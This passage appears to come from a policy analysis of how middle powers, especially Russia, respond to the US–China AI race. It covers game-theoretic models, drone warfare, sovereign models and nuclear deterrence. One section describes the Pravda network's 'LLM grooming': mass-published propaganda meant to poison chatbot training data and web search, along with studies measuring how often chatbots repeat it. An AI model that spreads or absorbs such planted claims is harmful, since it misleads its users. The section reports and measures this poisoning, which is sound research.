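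### A worked example

Suppose that a state has to choose between siding with a leader and spoiling. All the numbers here are illustrative. Siding is worth 60 if the patron keeps its word and 0 if it doesn't. Keeping its word includes being able to, so the probability is the $t$ of the Vassal's Wager. Spoiling is worth 80 if it works, which has a probability of 0.2, and 0 otherwise. The expected values are

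$$\text{siding} = 60t, \qquad \text{spoiling} = 0.2 \times 80 = 16.$$

Spoiling is better when $60t < 16$, that is, when $t$ is below about 0.27. A state that gave each of the four steps a probability of 0.72 would be almost indifferent.

More generally, let siding be worth $V$ if the patron keeps its word and $b$ if it doesn't, and let spoiling be worth $S$ with probability $q$ and $f$ if it fails. The threshold for trust is then

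$$t^{*} = \frac{qS + (1-q)f - b}{V - b}.$$

| What changes | Siding | Spoiling | Spoiling is better when trust is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60t | 16 | 0.27 |
| Spoiling works with probability 0.4 | 60t | 32 | 0.53 |
| The patron's promise is worth only 30 | 30t | 16 | 0.53 |
| A broken promise is worth −40 | 100t − 40 | 16 | 0.56 |
| Failed spoiling is worth −10 | 60t | 8 | 0.13 |
| Failed spoiling is worth −40 | 60t | −16 | never |
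| A broken promise and failed spoiling are both worth −40 | 100t − 40 | −16 | 0.24 |

The result depends heavily on what happens to a spoiler that fails. If the leader's retaliation inflicts a loss of 20 or more, spoiling is never the better choice in this example, however little the state trusts its patron. Nuclear weapons limit how harshly a leader dares to retaliate, so they could encourage spoiling without making it more likely to work. But when betrayal is as bad as retaliation, the threshold returns to about where it started, because a state that expects to lose everything either way has little reason to be careful.

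Suppose the state in the example can also hedge by buying from several suppliers and running open-weight models, and that this is worth 25 for certain. Hedging then always beats spoiling, so a state would spoil only if it had no decent fallback. Hedging also beats siding when trust is below 0.42.

This fits what happened after June, when America's allies trusted it less and looked for other suppliers. French and German intelligence agencies, for example, turned to European companies, according to The News International. The same reasoning also suggests that a leader turns other states into spoilers when it takes away their alternatives, for instance by demanding exclusivity from states it may later cut off.

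### Why a declining state might fight early

A preventive attack is the most violent kind of spoiling. Game Theory 101's *Preventive War* explains why a declining state might launch one. War is destructive, so two states would normally do better to settle. But if power is shifting, the declining state will get a worse settlement later, so it may prefer to fight now despite the losses. A pre-emptive attack, by contrast, is motivated by the advantage of striking first.

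A simplified version shows what such a war requires. Let the whole stake be worth 1. A state that fights now wins it with probability $p$ and pays a cost $c$, and a state that waits can expect to get $q'$ in a later settlement. It prefers war if

$$p - c > q'.$$

With $p = 0.5$, $c = 0.2$ and $q' = 0.1$, the state fights. With $p = 0.1$ it doesn't, even if waiting would leave it with nothing. A state that fears decline therefore fights only if it also has a fair chance of winning.

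That helps explain why the political scientist Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), expects strong states to start major wars. Other theorists had blamed rising challengers, but Copeland objects that a rising state should wait, since it can get what it wants more easily later. Germany's leaders started both world wars only after they saw their country declining, and declining great powers also brought on seven major wars before 1900.

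Copeland makes three claims. First, among states that seek security and can't be sure of one another's intentions, a dominant military power in decline is the most likely to start a major war. Second, if there are several great powers, the declining state needs a significant military lead over each of the others to start such a war, but if there are only two, it may attack even when it is roughly equal to or weaker than its rival. Third, war becomes more likely when the decline looks deep and inevitable. Copeland therefore separates military power from economic power and from potential power, the resources a state could draw on later. A state with a great army and a weak economy has the most reason to expect its position to keep getting worse.

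Copeland's theory gives more reason to worry about the two leaders than about most followers. France, India and Israel have not been dominant military powers in the relevant period. The theory partly fits Russia, since its nuclear arsenal rivals America's while its economy and AI industry are far weaker. But unlike the states in Copeland's two-sided cases, Russia would have to stop two rivals to recover its position, because China would take the lead if Russia wrecked the American AI programme.

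Dong Sun Lee offers a rival account, drawn from fourteen power shifts among great powers over two centuries. Lee thinks the main question is whether the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which is meant to win quickly, or an attrition strategy, which would mean a long fight with heavy losses. The AI equivalent of a manoeuvre strategy might be a cyberattack that its planners believed could disable the leader's data centres in a day. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies Copeland's argument to AI but doubts that the race will lead to war soon, partly because most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction.

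### What the example leaves out

The worked example treats a state as one person with steady aims, which no government is. Britain allowed Google to buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million. Many people saw the sale as a compliment to British AI, but Chatham House now counts it as a major strategic loss. European governments agree on the need for sovereign AI but compete to host the computers. The example also treats trust in a patron as a single number, though that trust may depend on who wins the next American election or on a president's quarrel with one company.

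The example also gives the state probabilities that it couldn't know. AI Frontiers lists three open questions: how useful AI will be in war compared with the economy, how far ahead the best models will stay, and whether American-controlled chips will stay scarce. A government that guessed wrong about any of these would put the wrong values into the formula.

A second-tier power might not even know how the race was going. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recalls that in 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters. An AI training run leaves no such dust, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably notice an American surge if it took months or years, but could miss a sudden jump. Most second-tier powers have weaker intelligence services than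 China and would presumably notice later.

Formal models of the AI race often leave out second-tier states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), for example, models the race as a game between the United States and China. That simplification is sensible for studying the leaders, but it can't show whether a third state's sabotage or defection would change their choices.

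In practice, states also combine responses. France keeps a nuclear force, supports Mistral, works through the EU and buys American chips. Some responses reinforce each other. If an ally can credibly turn to China, Washington has more reason to keep its promises, so hedging well can make siding with the US more useful. Other responses conflict. A state caught sabotaging a leader's data centres can't expect that leader to share its best models.

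### Which conditions favour which response

| Response | Time left | Nuclear arsenal | Allies | Scarce asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching up | many years | little help | needed to share the cost | chips, power and researchers |
| Asymmetric response | enough to build the cheaper means | optional | optional | skill in those means |
| Nuclear compensation | possible at short notice | essential | may object | unnecessary |
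| Spoiling | before the lead becomes decisive | limits retaliation | a state with few has less to lose | access to something the leader needs |
| Niche specialisation | years to build, fewer to use | little help | needed as customers | essential |
| Hedging | works best if progress is slow | optional | ties to several camps | good open-weight models help |
| Siding with a leader | possible at short notice | reduces dependence on the patron | one powerful patron | improves the terms |
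| Coordinating | years to reach agreement | little help | essential | worth more when pooled |

These are judgements about what usually helps, and the best choice also depends on a state's enemies. Chatham House thinks hedging suits technically skilled states that face no immediate threat to their existence, such as Singapore and Japan, while states in acute danger may do better to side with a leader in the race. Japan may be a weaker example than Singapore because of its security situation. Chatham House also thinks sharing works best among states that face common threats and trust one another.

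The leaders' policies can narrow other states' choices. AI Frontiers argues that if both leaders restricted their best models for military reasons, other states would have to choose one of them as a patron. They would need to be hard to replace and to prove that they could protect the models from theft. If the leaders mainly wanted sales, a state with a steady income from some niche could buy from both. The hardest case for followers would be if America restricted its models while China gave away models that were nearly as good. A state that chose the cheap Chinese models might find out too late that the American ones had become essential to its security.

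Most of these responses become less effective with time. Winter-Levy finds leverage over supply chains valuable in nearly every future, and most valuable in the dangerous ones, but it can take decades to build. Taiwan has its position in chips today because it invested in the early 1980s. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that the superpowers will build domestic replacements for foreign suppliers within "a handful of years". A state with a scarce asset should therefore bargain while the leading states still need it. A nuclear-armed state can wait longer, unless AI enables a leading state to find and destroy its weapons.

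## How does Russia respond to a lead it cannot match?

When Russia can't match a richer rival's technology, its strategists usually look for an asymmetric response, ideally one that makes the technology not worth its cost. Soviet scientists first used this idea about forty years ago, and Russian officers now apply it slightly differently to AI.

### The Soviet answer to Star Wars

In March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield that would have some of its weapons in orbit. A committee of Soviet scientists led by the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov studied how to beat it cheaply. The options included decoys, extra warheads, and faster-burning engines, which would give the shield less time to hit the rockets during launch, when they are easiest to see. The Soviet Union could also attack the orbiting weapons, which would cost much more to replace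 than to destroy.

Reagan's own advisers accepted the logic. Paul Nitze argued in 1985 that a shield made sense only if adding to it cost less than adding the missiles to overcome it. If stopping one more warhead costs the defender $D$, and adding one more costs the attacker $A$, Nitze's condition is $D < A$. But a poor attacker needs more than $A < D$, because a rich defender can simply outspend it. If the defender has $B$ times the attacker's budget, the attacker keeps ahead only if

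$$\frac{D}{A} > B.$$

A state with a tenth of its rival's money therefore needs a countermeasure more than ten times cheaper than whatever it counters.

Pavel Podvig studied official Soviet documents for *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) and found that Moscow quickly saw how to avoid a technological race and focused on better missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The United States never built the missile shield, but technical problems and the end of the Cold War contributed to that at least as much as Soviet actions did, so the episode is better evidence that the plan made sense than that it worked.

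### From missile shields to robots

In the RAND study *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, Marcinek and Han (2023) saw a growing consensus in Russia that AI and robotics could be the next asymmetric response. Robots promised a cheap but capable force, and the Russian military wanted them to replace soldiers, while other armies might only use them to assist soldiers. This had obvious appeal after the army performed poorly in Ukraine in 2022. But Russia had only put its first armed drone into service in late 2020, and it trailed the United States, Israel and China.

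Newer work makes the doctrine look less settled. For *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, Puranen and Kukkola (2025) reviewed a decade of Russian military journals, up to October 2024. They found that mostly Western scholars describe AI as Russia's asymmetric response, and that Russian authors seldom make the link. The Russian authors do write that AI weighs disproportionately in any comparison of forces, so a fairly small investment might cancel out a stronger enemy's power. Some expect it to make weapons five to fifteen times more effective. Writers in these journals also see AI as a threat, partly because it might help an enemy disarm Russia's nuclear forces. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, Russian military thinkers hope that AI combat systems will make up for Russia's weak air force, and even the hawks concede that the country's economy is too small to compete with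 the West in conventional arms.

In most of this writing, AI is the cheap weapon and the target is an expensive aircraft, tank or air-defence system. The Soviet scientists instead aimed their decoys at the leader's new technology itself. A drone that destroys a tank may be well worth its cost, but it does not reduce America's lead in AI.

### Cheap drones

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* has the most detailed account of the drones. Volunteers first built the Molniya in garages from foam and plywood, and the state then paid to mass-produce it. An operator picks a target on the video feed, and software on the drone tracks it by its contrast and movement. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues to the target without the operator. The software can't tell a tank from a van, but this isn't necessary because the operator has already chosen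 the target.

The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. The Lancet, an older Russian attack drone with similar abilities, costs around $50,000. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 apiece, the Molniyas would have cost $11 million and the Lancets $20 million. Because these figures count launches rather than hits, they show that Russia can afford many cheap autonomous drones, but not how much damage the drones do.

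The V2U drone goes further, finding its own targets with YOLOv5, a freely available image-recognition model, on a small Nvidia computer. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered in June and July 2025, but none in those from October and November. Without a modem, nobody can steer the drone after launch or call it off. CSIS concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and the evidence for the later drones is good.

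The evidence that V2Us hunt in groups is weaker. CSIS describes a case from May 2025 in which seven of them left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. But V2Us still carried modems then, so an operator may have been involved. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise each other by markings on their wings, but says this is an inference.

Russia's more ambitious projects have done worse. Kronshtadt, once a flagship drone maker, had been promoting AI-controlled swarms since 2021. CSIS found no sign that anyone had used them in combat, and by August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy. Kronshtadt had advertised its Orion drone as increasingly autonomous, but it turned out to be an ordinary piloted aircraft with a little automation.

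Sanctions hurt Russia's drones much less than its data centres. CSIS counted 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems, and more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. China supplied under 9%. A drone needs one small module, of a kind also used in cameras and factory robots, that smugglers can bring into Russia. A developer training a large model needs thousands of accelerators in one building, which are much harder to hide. This may explain better than any doctrine why Russia's clearest progress in AI has come in drones.

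Ukraine, the poorer side in this war, can also use cheap weapons to destroy expensive ones, and its drones have destroyed many Russian tanks. An asymmetric weapon that anyone can copy favours the side with less expensive equipment at risk, which is usually Ukraine.

### Jamming and hacking

Electronic warfare has come closer to the Soviet ideal. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that Russian jamming had pushed the success rate of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell, below 10%, according to confidential Ukrainian assessments. An Excalibur costs roughly $100,000, and one jammer can disrupt every shell within its range.

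But AI is eroding this advantage. Russia helped to prove the technology by using the Molniya's guidance to counter jamming and building the V2U without a modem. Ukraine and NATO can use the same methods against Russian jamming, since the software is free and runs on small chips. If most drones can soon finish an attack without a signal, Russia will lose jamming as one of its best cheap weapons.

Russian hackers have also done a lot of damage for little money. The NotPetya attack of June 2017, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world and cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate. About an hour before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, another attack disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems across Europe. Neither attack relied on AI or targeted it.

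CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024) found that Moscow puts significant emphasis on using AI in cyber operations. Russia wouldn't need its own frontier model for this, since open-weight models are close behind in cyber capabilities. But defenders in the leading countries get stronger models first and can use them to find and fix the flaws Russia would exploit, so it isn't clear which side gains more.

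### Propaganda for readers and for chatbots

One Russian effort does target the leaders' AI directly. In February 2024 the French agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, now usually called the Pravda network. It published over 3.6 million articles that year, nearly 10,000 a day, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites publish no original content and copy from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

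Hardly anyone reads the network's sites. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The low traffic is the main reason researchers suspect the network is writing for machines. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the tactic "LLM grooming", after the large language models (LLMs) that run chatbots.

False stories can reach a chatbot in two ways. A developer may train a model on web pages that contain them, and the model may then repeat them without citing anything. The chatbot may also find them while searching the web for an answer, in which case the answer includes a link. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found Pravda articles in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and further signs that models had learned from them.

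Three tests from 2025 looked at what chatbots actually told people. The first was by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues | Maristany de las Casas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false stories from the network, 450 answers | 13 prompts on Kremlin-linked claims, from two cities | 300 questions on the war in Ukraine, in five languages |
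| Repeated false claims | 33% of answers | 5% | not the aim |
| Referred to Russian sources | 56 answers (12%) linked to the network | 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites | about 18% cited state-linked or pro-Kremlin media |

NewsGuard's widely reported finding was that the chatbots repeated a falsehood in 33% of answers, or about 150. According to Riddle Russia, they debunked the story in 48% and declined to answer in 18%. Only 56 answers linked to the network, so at least 90 or so of the errors had no visible connection with it. Those errors may have come from training data or from other sites that carried the same story.

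Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower numbers than NewsGuard when they questioned ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to Pulse Z, most of the answers that mentioned Pravda sites were debunking them. The researchers blame "data voids", topics so obscure that no credible outlet has covered them, so a chatbot uses whatever it can find. Their sample was small. The two results are compatible, because NewsGuard picked stories that the network itself was spreading, which is where a void is most likely. NewsGuard's results show what can happen in the worst cases, and those of Alyukov and colleagues are probably closer to what an ordinary user would see.

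*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) measured how often chatbots cite Russian state media, which they can do without presenting the claims as true. The Odessa Journal reports that the share of answers citing these outlets rose to about 25% when the researchers asked deliberately manipulative questions.

By Nitze's standard this isn't a good weapon. Copying millions of articles costs little, but blocking a list of known websites costs even less, and TildeOpen's developers left the Pravda sites out of their training data. Russia can get around a list by passing stories through new sites. Lawfare describes another operation, Storm-1516, which spreads its stories so widely that they eventually appear in search results. That might make chatbots less reliable about obscure events in Ukraine, but it wouldn't make them worse at writing software or designing weapons, the abilities that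 would give a leader its advantage.

### Sovereign models with foreign parts

The state-controlled bank Sber develops GigaChat, and the search company Yandex develops YandexGPT. Sber presented GigaChat 4 in November 2026. *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet* (Chugueva, 2026) reports that the model can take in about a million tokens, or over 2,000 pages, at once. Putin said that week that Russia was betting on sovereign foundation models, according to ПРАЙМ. CSIS describes a more modest effort, in which Russian developers mostly adapt open-weight models, such as Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China, and Russia's national AI strategy leaves the frontier to the United States and China.

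The strategy aims to raise Russia's computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. About 1,000 H100 chips can do that at the low precision common in AI training, but it would take up to about 30,000 at the high precision scientists use for simulations. The world already has the equivalent of 17 million H100s, so even if the target refers to high precision, Russia's capacity in 2030 would be less than 0.2% of today's world total.

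People at Sber are fairly frank about Russia's lag. Anton Frolov, who runs its generative AI work, told Vesti in October 2026 that Russian models were about six months behind China's and perhaps twelve months behind the best American ones, mainly because of a shortage of chips. The radio station Говорит Москва reported that Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, feared the lag would last. BFM.ru reported that Russian specialists at a conference in September expected it to widen.

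The new AI law, which Putin signed on 26 July 2026, allows for this weakness. Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* describes the law's two categories of model. A Russian developer must control a "sovereign" model throughout its life and be able to reproduce it in full. A "national" model may contain foreign components with open licences. Both must run in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and the government must confirm that both respect Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The law took effect in September, but the detailed rules on who qualifies are not due until March 2027.

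T-Bank's models, which began as Alibaba's Qwen, could presumably qualify as national but not as sovereign. IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* argues that the whole law inadvertently shows Russia has almost no sovereign AI to regulate. That seems a little harsh, since most of what Putin says he wants is AI that nobody abroad can switch off, and a copy of Qwen on a Russian ministry's own servers meets that requirement.

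The values test probably matters more to the Kremlin than to Russia's position in the race. The law does not list forbidden questions, so developers will have to guess what officials want, and the safest choice is to make their models refuse more questions. The Atlantic Council cites a 2025 study in which GigaChat and YandexGPT often declined to answer. This censorship keeps foreign ideas out, but it also makes the chatbots worse.

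### Selling sovereignty and electricity

The law also makes exports a national goal. In June Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin said the bank was looking for customers in Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania that want their own AI but can't afford to build it. He admitted the first systems might be slower and less advanced than the best foreign ones, but promised they would be cheaper and easier to adapt.

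The Atlantic Council objects that nobody has said what the customer would own. A government that received a copy of the model and ran it at home would gain some independence. But renting access to a server in Moscow would only replace dependence on another foreign supplier with dependence on Russia, whose security services have wide powers over data held in the country. Sber also has to compete with Qwen and DeepSeek, which are probably better and are free to download. Its best customers may be governments that want help with installation and political filtering and don't mind who provides it.

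*The rise of AI sovereignty* (Asmolov, 2026) analyses the spread of the phrase "AI sovereignty" as reflexive control, a Soviet idea about shaping how others see a situation so that they choose what suits you. If many states come to believe that each government should control AI within its own borders, Russia benefits even where it sells nothing.

Russia's other offer is cheap energy for foreign data centres, the "global advantage" that Putin claimed in Shenzhen. The saving would be small. A leading AI chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so electricity that is five cents per kilowatt-hour cheaper saves around $600 a year on a chip that costs perhaps $30,000. Developers are short of large amounts of power that they can get soon, and Russia is already failing to supply that to its own data-centre builders.

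Sanctions weaken the offer further. The American embargo covers chips bound for Russia, whoever owns them, so a foreign company could equip a data centre there only with Chinese or smuggled hardware, and China has few chips to spare. The data centre would also be close enough to a war to be attacked.

### What holds Russia back

Most of Russia's limits make one another worse. Imports of graphics processors and other AI-related chips were 84% lower in 2024 than in the years before the 2022 invasion, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by the Atlantic Council. The figure omits some shipments through third countries, so the real decline was smaller. In May 2026 Sber said it was looking for Chinese chips to run GigaChat, but a Chinese supplier could also cut Russia off, as its previous supplier did.

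Many IT specialists left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and the government has cut civilian research while it pays for the war. Russia spent about 0.94% of its GDP on research and development in 2023, compared with 2.6% in China. The government wants universities to produce 15,500 AI graduates a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022. It also expects to need nearly a million drone specialists by then, and the army and arms factories are recruiting from the same population.

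Putin presents AI as a way to make up for the shortage of workers, and in principle it could be. Automation is worth more where labour is scarce, and a second-rate model can still sort invoices or inspect pipelines. But companies need engineers to install these systems and computers to run them. IntelliNews puts the whole Russian market for AI software at $318 million in 2025, which is too little to suggest that AI is about to replace many workers.

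### Strategy or habit?

Russia would probably have done most of this without an AI race. It needed cheap drones and jammers for the war in Ukraine. Its hackers did their worst damage in 2017, when language models could barely write a paragraph. Its reliance on foreign hardware is older still. The Soviet chip industry collapsed with the Soviet Union, and by 2014 about 90% of Russian spending on IT infrastructure went to foreign suppliers, according to The Russia Program. Russian programmers got good at algorithms partly because that work didn't need factories. Some of the people are also the same. Puranen and Kukkola cite Andrei Kokoshin, who worked on the asymmetric response to Reagan's missile shield, on AI and deterrence.

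Russia's response also includes some deliberate strategy. The AI law and its export clauses are new, and so is the attempt to influence chatbots, if that is what the Pravda network is for. In February 2026 Putin set up a presidential commission on AI whose members include the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service. The national strategy concentrates on applications, which is sensible for a country with so few chips, whether Russia planned it that way or had no alternative.

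But these policies deal only with particular dangers. Sovereign models protect Russia against a cut-off and against foreign ideas, and drones help it fight Ukraine and perhaps NATO. The decoys were meant to make Reagan's shield a bad investment, but none of these policies would do the same to an American data centre. If the United States or China reached a decisive strategic advantage, Russia would have to fall back on its nuclear weapons.

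## Can nuclear weapons make up for losing in AI?

Nuclear weapons might keep a state safe even if it loses the AI race. This argument assumes that a state able to retaliate with nuclear weapons deters others from threatening its survival, and that AI won't soon take that ability away. If both are true, even a state with superintelligence couldn't safely conquer Russia or France, or make them give up anything they would fight a nuclear war to keep.

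The argument that nuclear weapons can make up for losing in AI depends on the second-strike force, the weapons that would survive an enemy's first attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) say nuclear deterrence played a central part in keeping the United States and the Soviet Union out of total war, because whichever attacked first could expect the other to destroy it in return.

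Countries have long used nuclear weapons to make up for other military weaknesses. In the 1950s NATO threatened nuclear retaliation because it couldn't match the Soviet army. In 1993 Russia, whose army had badly deteriorated, dropped the Soviet promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Weakness in AI would be a new reason to do the same.

### What retaliation deters

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, defended the first premise in a podcast interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. They argue that the outcome of a dispute between nuclear powers depends less on which side is stronger than on which side cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the American and South Korean economies together are a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Yet the United States can't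 force Russia or North Korea to give up what matters most to them, and it's hard to see why doubling a thousandfold advantage would change that.

The same cases show how little this protection covers. North Korea is safe from invasion but remains desperately poor. Russia's arsenal prevented neither the chip embargo nor attacks on the arsenal itself. *Running to Stand Still* (Kofman, 2026) reports that Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked Russian air bases in 2025 and removed nine heavy bombers from service. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The threat of nuclear retaliation therefore seems to deter conquest, but it can't restore access to an AI model or stop a country from falling behind economically.

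Winter-Levy also doubts that a country leading in AI would use a decisive advantage if it had one. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public wouldn't stand for it. This precedent is weak reassurance, because the United States had only about fifty bombs as late as 1948, so an attack might not have won the war.

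### Finding trucks

AI might help with each of the three ways an attacker could defeat a second-strike force. The attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike. It could also stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or shoot down whatever the victim launched.

Russia and China keep some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them for launchers much faster. Speed matters because a truck keeps moving after a satellite has seen it. If it drives at speed $v$ and the attacker's information is $t$ hours old, the truck could be anywhere in an area of up to

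$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

If a missile truck can drive at 40 kilometres an hour, an attacker who saw it half an hour ago has about 1,260 square kilometres to bombard, compared with about 13 if the sighting is three minutes old. Cutting the delay to a tenth cuts the area to a hundredth, and so reduces the number of warheads the attacker needs. The defender can quadruple the area by using a truck that drives twice as fast, but real trucks mostly keep to roads, which leaves the attacker less to bombard.

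An attacker would need radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, to track the trucks continuously. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT thesis, MacDonald simulated constellations of these satellites against model nuclear forces. A working system needed at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. Defenders could also use cheap or already available countermeasures, such as netting over roads and dummy launchers, so MacDonald thought the system unlikely to threaten mobile missiles in practice. In a crisis, a defender could also attack the satellites, though that might start the war it was trying to deter.

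### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are also so quiet that they occasionally collide with one another. An AI system could combine faint clues from sonar, instruments that detect a steel hull's effect on Earth's magnetic field, and satellite searches for surface wakes.

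But combining clues doesn't remove the noise. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) stresses the trade-off between missing real submarines and raising false alarms. If an attacker divided the ocean into a million squares, and its system wrongly reported a submarine in one of every thousand empty squares, the attacker would have to check about a thousand false contacts and perhaps ten real ones before the submarines moved.

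A country can make its missile submarines harder to find with jamming and with decoys that play recordings of submarines. It can also use the new sensors itself. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in "bastions", defended waters near home such as the Barents Sea. Underwater drones and fixed sensors are easier to maintain there than off an enemy's coast, so Stefanick expects the technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them. Stefanick also expects American, Russian and Chinese missile submarines to stay reliable for at least twenty years.

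*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews the technologies that people most often say will expose submarines. Sanchez found that only using AI to process passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) improved detection, and that the gains were incremental. Sanchez thinks missile submarines are highly unlikely to come under threat in the coming decades.

Some analysts expect new technology to make missile submarines easier to find. ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) predicted that the submarines' advantages would probably disappear. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, wrote in 2025 that AI, drone ships and new sensors were already making the ocean transparent. Asia Times reports that he expects the ocean to become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also describes Chinese articles in which a network of sensors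 would cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the British think tank RUSI caution that such a network would need several layers of linked sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on the sounds each target makes.

Sanchez and Stefanick have the better case at present, because it rests on how sound and light behave in water, which a better algorithm can't change. The Cold War still gives defenders reason to be careful. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet navy was slow to adapt. Its submarines were more exposed than most people knew, although America never came close to finding all of them at once.

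### Shooting down missiles and cutting off orders

The Trump administration's planned missile shield, Golden Dome, would put interceptors in orbit, as Reagan's would have done. The interceptors would circle the Earth, so most would be out of range when a missile took off. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) estimates the size of such a system from the "absentee ratio", the number of interceptors in orbit for each one in position to fire. At an illustrative ratio of 50, an enemy that added twenty missiles to one field could force the defender to put a thousand more interceptors in orbit. Any shield in low orbit has this problem.

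According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a missile defense system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years. It might stop North Korea's missiles, but certainly not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but only with good data on the decoys, and an enemy could spoil that data by staging misleading tests.

Cyberattacks on command systems are harder to assess. America's nuclear command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some states' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them. A good AI hacker might still blind the warning radars or delay an order. The attacker would be taking a great risk, because it couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered intrusion would look like the start of a nuclear attack. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent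 retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed, and Soviet engineers built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if the leadership was dead.

### What a very large lead could buy

Most of these obstacles can be overcome, but at great expense, and Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that expense to fall. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the design, testing and paperwork in aerospace and make military hardware ten times cheaper. The country leading in AI could then afford radar satellites to watch the oceans and roads, underwater drones to follow each submarine, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile it stops still costs $1 million, so the shield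 would pass Nitze's test.

Pimpale's figures don't quite support a tenfold saving. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, where research takes 28–48% of spending, administration 21–22%, and production the remaining 31–51%. If AI made research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where his evidence is weaker. He points out that a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can sell for over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. That shows how much costs could fall for one component, but not for a whole missile.

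He also assumes that the follower's costs stay the same. But the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones, and a Russian missile designer could use them too. The gap in costs would become dangerous only if the closed models' lead became much larger than it is today, or if the follower had too few chips to run the models it could get.

Pimpale's argument about casualties is more worrying. Cold War missiles were inaccurate and needed huge warheads, so even a perfect first strike would have killed millions of people with fallout. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with very small warheads, and he puts the possible toll in the tens of thousands. With a toll that low, a president might consider a first strike that he or she would otherwise never order.

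Speed could matter more than cost. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress gives a leader new military abilities with how fast its rivals adapt. If the leader is faster, its rivals' weapons become vulnerable for a time. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites and have years to respond, but they might not notice that an AI system had learned to extract much more from intelligence the leader already collects. An unnoticed improvement of this kind seems the most plausible way for AI to undermine deterrence without warning.

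Forecasts that assume one nation will be able to disable other countries' nuclear arsenals tend to leave out how this would work. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a forum post, starts from the idea that a nation might become able to do this with minimal retaliation, and a commenter objected that the post never explains how. Even a superintelligent adviser would have to persuade a president to fire hundreds of nuclear weapons based on a plan that nobody could rehearse.

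### How many launchers are enough?

Suppose that an attacker destroys each launcher with probability $p$, and that each result is independent, which means that the fate of one launcher has no bearing on the fate of another. The chance that none of $n$ launchers survives is

$$P(\text{none survives}) = p^n.$$

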